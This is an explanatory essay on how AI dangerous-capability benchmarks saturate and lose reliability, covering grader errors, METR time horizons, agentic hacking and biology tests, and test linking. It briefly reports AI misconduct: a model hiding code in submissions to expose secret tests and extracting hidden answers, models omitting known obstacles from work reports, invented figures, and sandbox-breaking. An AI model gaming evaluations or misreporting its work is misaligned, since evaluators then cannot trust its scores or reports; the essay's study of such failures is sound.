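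Near the top of the scale, the estimate depends mostly on how often the grader fails good answers. If it passes only 90% of good answers, the same observed score implies a true rate of 96%. But cutting the share of bad answers it passes from 10% to 5% barely changes the original estimate. To judge from a high score how close a model is to perfect, a developer therefore has to test its grader on many answers known to be good. Measuring a pass rate of 95% to within two points takes about 460 of them.

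Developers often check a grading model by how frequently it agrees with a human expert, but this figure becomes less informative as a test saturates. If two graders each pass half of the answers at random, they agree 50% of the time. If each passes 90% at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

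When graders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is 0.80 if they pass half of the answers but only 0.44 if they pass 90% of them. Two chemists agreeing and a third disagreeing is too little data to calculate kappa.

A rubric can also reward length. Suppose an experiment could have failed for eight equally likely reasons. A model that names one at random will be right one time in eight, while a model that lists four will include the right one half the time. If graders only check whether the answer contains the right reason, the second model will score four times as high on average, although its user still has four reasons to check. Designers can limit the length, ask for a single best diagnosis or deduct points for wrong ones. Rubrics can reward unfounded confidence too. A grader who checks only whether a plan gives a figure will reward invented figures like those Anthropic's testers found in Mythos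 5's work.

Outsiders often can't tell how well a developer has dealt with these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to its long-form biology questions and 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA.

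Lower costs encourage developers to use model graders instead of experts. *Review of the CB risk determination* gives a range of hourly rates for relevant specialists that includes $200. At that rate, an expert who needs 15 minutes per answer costs $50 per grade. A grading model that uses 10,000 tokens per answer at $50 per million tokens costs 50 cents. Eight attempts at each of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions would produce 1,248 answers, which would cost about $62,000 to grade by hand and about $600 with a model. Having experts identify the 460 good answers needed to check the grader would cost at least another $23,000. A developer could reuse those answers for later models as long as the new models wrote similar ones.

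### Why Anthropic is dropping the screening test

Grading errors are the main reason Anthropic intends to retire its DNA-order screening test. A program grades the designs, and for some criteria its rules may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would not. Every model gets the maximum score on two of the five criteria. Models score differently on the other three, which concern whether the design would work as intended, but Anthropic is not confident that these differences would affect real-world success.

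Mythos 5.1 succeeded for only one of the ten targets, and only once. Even a small grading error rate could produce that result. If a grader wrongly passed 2% of non-functional designs and a model submitted 50 of them, there would be one false pass on average. A grader could also hide a dangerous ability by wrongly failing a design that was sound but unexpected.

Testers can't settle such doubts by experiment, because they would have to make the dangerous thing. Experts could review the designs, but that would be slow, and they would still be predicting whether a design works. Anthropic therefore can't treat a low score as reassuring or a high score as proof of danger.

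### When models know more than their graders

A rubric lets a grader assess answers from someone more knowledgeable, just as a teaching assistant with a good answer sheet can mark work they could not have done themselves. This works as long as good answers resemble the ones its writers expected. As models improve, more of their good answers may be unfamiliar, and the grader may fail more of them.

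Suppose the true share of good answers rises from 80% to 95%, while the share of good answers that the grader recognises falls from 95% to 80%. If the grader passes 10% of bad answers in both cases, the observed score drops from 78% to 76.5%. The model now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its lower score would reassure a developer who used it to rule out danger.

Something similar may already happen in safety tests of how models handle sensitive requests. When Claude Fable 5.2's scores slipped on some of these tests, Zvi guessed that the model was often right and the rubric wrong. Developers can look for this problem by asking experts to review failed answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote them. The rubric is out of date if experts accept a growing share of those answers with each new model.

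*Review of the CB risk determination* warns that expert grading may become impractical as models improve faster, and urges developers to build more automated tests. But the screening test was automated, and it failed because the program could not recognise a good design. A compromise is to have several models grade every answer and send experts only those the models disagree on. If the models disagreed on 10% of TroubleshootingBench's 1,248 answers, experts would need about 31 hours instead of 312. Experts would also have to check a random sample of the remaining answers, because models trained on similar literature are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

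## Do long tasks for autonomous agents keep models challenged?

Long tasks for AI agents avoid some of the trouble with graders, because a program can often check the result. For example, it can check whether an agent reached its target in a simulated network, so nobody has to foresee every good route. Designers can also make these tasks harder by adding steps, without finding rarer knowledge to test. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps.

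### Why length makes a task harder

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.99³², or about 72%. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each step has only a 19% chance. Both agents would score near the maximum on a test of single steps, but the long task separates them clearly and leaves more room for better agents to score higher.

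The headroom that long tasks provide can disappear quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate halves to 0.5%, it can finish a 138-step task just as often. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so four halvings would bring a test that is 16 times too long for today's agents within their reach.

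Real agents often notice a mistake and try again, which makes long tasks much easier than this model predicts. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its attempts at each step. Without recovery, it would finish 32 steps only 3% of the time. If it notices nine out of ten failures and can retry as often as it likes, it eventually gets each step right 98.9% of the time (0.90 ÷ 0.91) and finishes the task 70% of the time. If it notices 99 out of 100 failures, it finishes 97% of the time, even though each attempt still succeeds only 90% of the time. Retries use tokens, which may be one reason why hacking agents do so much better with larger token budgets. But an agent may be unable to retry after some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of its data or alerting a defender.

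The steps aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a fair coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed only once in 64. The pattern suggests that agents often fail because a task requires a particular skill they lack, and that longer tasks are more likely to require such a skill. Running the agent again won't help with these tasks, but a new model with the missing skill may suddenly pass a whole group of them.

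Length adds difficulty only if the parts of a task depend on each other. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that someone can understand only if they remember the earlier ones.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

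Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. The version that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR estimates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a task length of four. If METR has no reliable timing, it relies on an estimate.
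2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious ones.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, which gives a confidence interval.

The curve has the form

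chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

With *β* = 0.6, close to the slope implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 1.2-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 46% of the time, and an agent with twice its horizon would succeed 56% of the time. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each task counts once, a score near 50% on these 31 has a standard error of about nine points, so we could barely distinguish the two agents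 using these tasks.

### When few tasks remain unsolved

The 50% horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent fails many of the longest tasks, METR has results on both sides of that point. If it passes most of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, so the estimate depends increasingly on the curve's assumed shape.

Opus 4.6 reached this stage in early 2026, when METR's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end was more than twice the length of METR's longest task, since METR had no task longer than 30 hours. In March, METR (2026) examined how much the central estimate would change under other reasonable analysis choices. Some of the figures below come from applying METR's percentage changes to the 12-hour estimate.

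| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Use another plausible curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

In the second row, giving the model better results on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter, which seems paradoxical. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep curve can't account for such failures, so METR's method fitted a shallower one, which stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, but the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

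METR found that the drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. The drop looks like a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR favors the explanation that a few tasks can move the estimate by several hours.

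All of these changes lower the estimate, so the published figure may well overstate how capable Opus 4.6 was. But a developer who wants to rule out danger needs a firm upper limit, and none of these changes provides one. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

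The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that plenty of headroom remained on METR's existing tasks if testers required 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. An 80% threshold does leave more room for measurement, since the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data. But for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves to the data raises that horizon by as much as 100%. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

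A stricter reliability standard may also be the wrong one for a dangerous capability. An attacker who can try repeatedly and discard the failures may not need a reliable agent. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that retrying helps less than this in practice, because the model failed every attempt on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. Reliability matters more for threats such as automated AI research, where an agent would have to build on its own earlier work for months.

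### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues) added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, which restored some room to measure improvement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and METR's March analysis of its older tasks found that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. With an error that large, a task listed at 40 hours would really take an expert less than 10 hours or more than 160. Random errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but the times for the longest tasks are especially likely to be overestimates, because a task can rank among the longest just because its time was overestimated.

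The November update also included tasks that a program can't grade. Besides designing new evaluations, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. METR (2026) had used similar material in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. A set of rated conceptual arguments was one of the five tasks it ran in ten business days of access.

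Models have more room to improve on this kind of work than on coding, but that room is harder to measure. If models are graded against human ratings, a model with better judgement than the raters will lose points whenever it disagrees with them. METR also has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve. According to Faisal, METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

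### Simulated networks and an unknown maximum

Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on AISI's suite of separate hacking tasks. AISI's simulated networks require more planning, because an agent has to work out for itself how to get from one machine to the next, and what it finds at one stage determines what it can do later. Besides The Last Ones, AISI built Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

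Evaluators can also give partial credit on a task with many steps, which helps when models still rarely complete the whole task. The table again uses the simple model in which the first failure ends an attempt at a 32-step task.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

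The first two agents would probably each fail ten attempts out of ten, so a pass-or-fail score would miss the difference between them. Counting steps shows that the second gets more than twice as far. AISI could therefore see each generation of models improve on its networks before complete attacks became common. Complete success can still come suddenly, as it did when GPT-6 Astra took AISI's hardest hacking test.

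Partial credit can also exaggerate danger. An agent that completes 31 steps but fails the last one may have achieved nothing an attacker wants. Testers therefore need both the partial-credit score and the rate of full completion, and a threshold should specify which one counts.

On some tests, nobody knows the highest possible score. ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, includes some tasks that may be impossible. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341, or 39%. If 500 of the tasks are solvable, it has solved 68% of those. If only 400 are, it has solved 85%, and the test is close to saturation even though most of its tasks remain unsolved.

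Testers could estimate the maximum by comparing which tasks two models solve, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose a second model solved 300 tasks, including 250 (73%) of the 341 that the first model solved. If it solved the same share of all solvable tasks, there would be about 409 of them. The true number is probably higher, because models tend to succeed on the same easy tasks.

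Designers can make sure that every task is solvable by writing a working solution for each one, as Zhang and colleagues did for Cybench. But then the test contains only problems that its designers could solve. ExploitGym can include harder tasks, but its failures are difficult to interpret. Each of the 341 successes proves that the model can build that attack, while the 528 failures could be due to the model's limits or to tasks that can't be solved.

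### Biology tasks for agents

Agent tests in biology have to replace the laboratory with something a computer can run. An agent can do most of ABC-Bench by writing code, which makes its tasks quick to run and mark. But models that improve at programming will probably improve at these tasks too, so the benchmark may saturate about as fast as software tests do.

The simulated laboratory in which Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to a real project. The agent has to deal with its own mistakes, so the test measures its ability to recover from errors, which makes a large difference over many steps. But the simulator includes only the kinds of failure its designers built in, and a real experiment can go wrong for reasons nobody thought of. The simulator also can't test whether a person would have the manual skill to follow the agent's instructions.

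The test does not yet have a threshold score that would count as evidence of danger. OpenAI can use it to compare models, but nobody can say how much decision headroom it has. A threshold could be based on how well trained scientists do in the same simulator. If 20 scientists each needed two eight-hour days, at $150 an hour, their time would cost $48,000. Their results would show when an agent matches them at running the simulated project, but not how much the agent would help an attacker in a real laboratory.

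### What a long test costs

Human timings are the main reason long tests are expensive. In January 2026, METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One timing per task isn't enough, because skilled people differ so much in speed. Based on the spread METR found, 80% of single timings should lie within a factor of 2.7 of a task's true length. Averaging four people's times would cut that factor to about 1.6. For a 40-hour task, four timings take 160 hours and cost $24,000 at $150 an hour. Timing 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, not counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks.

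METR's estimates of task length can also be inaccurate because they average only the successful human attempts. A task that most people fail can look short because the few who finish it are fast. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, lowering the limit to 1.5 times the estimate would take about 130 long tasks. These tasks would have to be close to the model's horizon, so the next few generations of models would need even longer tasks.

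Computing can cost more than the human work. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it measured agents' progress in a contest to speed up AI training. Six attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost $1.8 million at $10,000 per run. Testers who spend far less risk underestimating what a determined user could achieve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Those sums probably cover many separate jobs, but a well-funded attacker could spend as much on one.

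### Faulty tasks and unintended shortcuts

A long task has many parts that can break. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a loophole let a model pass without doing the work. In total, METR corrected or dropped 40% of a suite that researchers had been citing for almost a year, though some of the changes affected only the human completion times.

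Stronger models are also better at finding loopholes. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

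Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It passes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they leave those attempts out and 70% if they count them as passes. The tasks are longer than the agent's 50% horizon under the first method and shorter under the other two. Testers could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, which is the cleanest solution but the slowest.

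None of the three figures shows what the agent would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure is risky when a developer wants to rule out danger, because the agent may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. In a hacking test, breaking out of the intended exercise may itself be evidence of hacking skill.

A grader who reads only an agent's own report of its work could also give credit for an unfinished job, so testers need to check the result itself. In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

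### Do tidy tasks exaggerate what agents can do?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin relies on a list, published by METR's own researchers, of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which excludes most questions of judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Witkin also objects that the people whose times were used as the human baseline were a small and biased sample.

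METR accepts much of this. It says that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's daily work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In its defence, METR argues that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from very different starting points. On that view, the chart is a better guide to the pace of progress than to what an agent can do in a particular job.

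Naam has tried to measure the gap between METR's projections and agents' performance on real work inside AI companies. Agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Much of this gap may reflect differences in people's prior knowledge. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR bases its times on. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold, or about two doublings.

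Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

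This criticism applies most to tests of automated AI research, where an agent would have to do the full range of a company's work, including the parts that require judgement. It matters less in cybersecurity, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the agent and can easily tell whether an attack has worked. But real networks have defenders, who may react to a mistake that would have no consequences in a simulation.

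Tidy tasks are still useful for ruling out danger. If an agent can't complete an attack with clear instructions, no opponents and unlimited retries, it is unlikely to manage a similar attack under worse conditions. Once it can, a developer needs messier tasks to measure how much real conditions hold it back, and those are the hardest to score.

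## How can a test be renewed without losing comparability?

Models will eventually master messier tasks too, and designers will have to change the test again. Each change makes progress harder to track. If last year's model scored 73% on the old version and this year's scores 50% on a harder one, the scores alone don't show whether models have improved. This matters to developers because they often begin by asking whether a new model is more capable than one they have already judged safe.

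### Four ways to renew a test

| Method | Does it add difficulty? | Does it remove contamination? | Can new scores be compared with old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harder questions to a fixed core | Yes | Only for the new questions | Yes, through the core |
| Draw questions from new events | Not by itself | Yes, until models train on them | Only if difficulty stays steady |
| Generate variants automatically | Only if the program can also make harder ones | Mostly | Yes, if the variants are equally hard |
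| Replace the whole test | If the designers choose harder material | Yes | Only if some models take both tests |

Software flaws are a convenient source of new events. Researchers publish them constantly, and details published after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. But new flaws aren't necessarily harder to find. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A fresh batch of similar flaws would guard against memorised answers but leave little room to measure further improvement.

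The difficulty of new material can also drift. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox, and one of its engineers said each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". A test built each year from the remaining bugs would get harder, so models could improve without scoring higher.

Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems inside the company. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from before engineers solved the problem. New problems keep arising, and the engineers' solutions provide the answers. But when Anthropic added problems in 2026, it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

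A program can generate variants of a task by changing the numbers in a calculation or the layout of a simulated network. This works best when the program can also compute the new answer. It can't do that for a question about a failed virology experiment, so a specialist would have to check each variant.

When a test is replaced, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless testers run some models on both versions. Even a change in how testers run the same questions can shift scores. One such change on the Virology Capabilities Test lowered Opus 5's score from 59% to 55% and raised Mythos 5's from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. If testers hadn't run both models both ways, a later reader could have mistaken either shift for a difference between models.

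### Linking two versions through shared questions

Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them on one scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

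Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so each test's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose designers set zero at the average difficulty of each version's questions, and ten questions appear in both versions. These ten are fairly hard for the old version, with an average difficulty of 0.5, but easy for the new one, with an average of −1.5. Because the questions are the same, the two zero points must be 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0 units apart. Adding 2.0 to every result from the new version puts it on the old scale.

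| | Chance on an average question in its own version | Ability on that version's scale | Ability on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model, old version | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This year's model, new version | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |

This year's model is one unit better despite its lower score, and it would have about an 88% chance of correctly answering an average question from the old version.

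Ten shared questions link the two scales roughly. If the gap between the scales varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.19, which is small compared with the one-unit improvement. A leaked question can cause a larger error. If one of the ten now looks three units easier because it leaked, the estimated gap grows from 2.0 to 2.3, and every model that takes the new version appears 0.3 units more capable than it is. Designers can catch this by calculating the gap for each question separately, since it would be about 2 for nine of them and about 5 for the leaked one.

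The link also weakens if the shared questions are too easy for the models. A rise from 50% to 51% correct represents 0.04 units of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% represents 0.7, so one lucky answer near a perfect score can shift the whole scale. Designers can avoid this by running older, weaker models on the new version, as long as those models are still available.

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* gives one reason for the Rasch model's special status: under it, an AI model's total score contains all the information the test gives about its ability. Real questions vary in sharpness, so most AI indices add a second parameter for this.

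### Indices that outlive their benchmarks

Linking can also join whole benchmarks, so that no single one has to last. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its staff took part. The method became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

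1 ÷ (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on the benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on the one with a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability.

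The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are, because few models have done well on them yet. This is a drawback for evaluators, who most need to know how far a hard new test is from what current models can do. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI applied a version of the index to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which together give a longer record of a dangerous skill than any one of them could.

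Anthropic has its own version, based on internal benchmark results, and uses it to judge whether AI is speeding up its research. In September 2026 it gave these estimates:

| Model | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of these three models is uncertain. In a statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic said its earlier pace of improvement was about 13.6 points a year. At that pace, the interval for Mythos 5.1 is as wide as more than nine months of progress.

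Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it updates the data, so old models' scores shift slightly. This keeps models comparable within each edition. But if a company set a warning threshold at, say, 165 points, an update could move a model across it even though the model hadn't changed. It would be safer to tie the threshold to the results of a particular model or group of people.

### Order without distance

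Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such scales can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The distances depend on the curve that converts scores into capability, and the data don't determine which curve is right. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another from 90% to 95%. The second improvement is half as large as the first in raw points, 1.8 times as large on the logistic curve used above, and 1.4 times as large on the bell curve, which has a similar shape.

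The choice of benchmarks can also affect the measured trend. Epoch's index seems to show progress accelerating in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But designers also began releasing many reasoning benchmarks then, and Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests rather than from the models, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

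METR's time horizons are measured in a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that they solve the problem. METR estimates that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

This objection matters less for some safety decisions than for others. To decide whether a model has passed a threshold defined by expert performance, a developer needs to know only whether it ranks above the experts on a relevant test. However, people and models may not fit on the same scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single measure of difficulty does not work for both.

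The objection is serious for thresholds based on acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met by a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, and Anthropic uses its index as part of the evidence. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A different curve or set of benchmarks could change that ratio even if the models stayed the same. Anthropic also measures its research speed in other ways but keeps most of those measures private, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the index, which is the evidence most exposed to Lewis's criticism.

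### How METR's revision changed the trend

For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, leaving 228. The new tasks came from a collection METR already used, but they had passed its quality checks only after the first version appeared. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available or needed major changes to run.

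The trend changed because METR's horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

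These differences matter for forecasts. If we start from each version's estimate for Opus 4.5 and apply the trend since 2023, models would reach a 40-hour horizon about four months earlier on the new suite than on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is within the old estimate's margin of error.

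METR changed its testing software as well, so it ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. For o3, the software change cut the horizon by 17%, from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raised it by 55%, to 121. Without this intermediate step, readers would have seen only the overall increase of 29%.

The old suite already gave roughly tenfold annual growth in horizons for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* presented the revision as confirmation that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, but the choice of starting date had a larger effect on the growth rate than the new tasks did.

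Lewis suspects that combining different kinds of tasks can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of its longer ones from another. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. Designers could test for this by including tasks of similar length from both collections.

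### What happens when nobody adds harder tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what gaps in testing cost. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests never overstate it. Evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. Each stretch of the scale has a sensitivity, *k*, which is higher where tests are better. Once a model's true danger has passed the threshold by a distance *d*,

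chance that no test has detected the crossing = e^(−*kd*)

If sensitivity varies, *kd* is added up over each stretch. In the examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The results below correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for strong tests, 0.5 for weak ones, and 0.1 where there is little testing.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if detected |
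|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, little beyond | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, little beyond | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The last two rows resemble a test suite that designers have stopped renewing. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it excludes the 41% of cases in which nobody ever notices the crossing. A developer who looked only at the average delay could wrongly conclude that leaving the tests unrenewed had improved them.

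Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests of severe danger and tests near the current frontier. If evaluators test only near the frontier, models can outpace them, and their estimates fall further and further behind. Testing only for severe danger gives them no warning as models approach it, and they may cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late also makes the work harder, because evaluators must build more tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

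The model doesn't determine how the budget should be split, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They could not work out the sensitivity of any real test suite. The assumption that tests never overstate danger also leaves out the most common dispute about a passed test, which is whether it shows danger at all. Dividing the budget is still sensible, but the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

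### Who pays, and who chooses the new test?

Developers pay for much of this work, and they release models faster than anyone can build tests. Anthropic published system cards on May 28, June 9, June 30, July 24 and September 1, 2026, an average of one every 24 days. At that rate, about seven more models would appear during the six months it might take to build a new test. Independent groups can't easily keep up either. METR says it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

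Renewing a test takes less work when new events supply problems that somebody else has already solved. Anthropic's engineers, for example, had to solve the CoBench problems anyway. Human baselines are harder to replace. Dyno Therapeutics has been collecting human results for its RNA task since 2018, and a new task would start with none.

A developer that chooses its own new tests can also change the standard to suit itself. Anthropic no longer runs its saturated tests of AI research. It now cites CoBench, and thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on it. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, so a sceptic could say that Anthropic replaced tests its models passed with one they fail.

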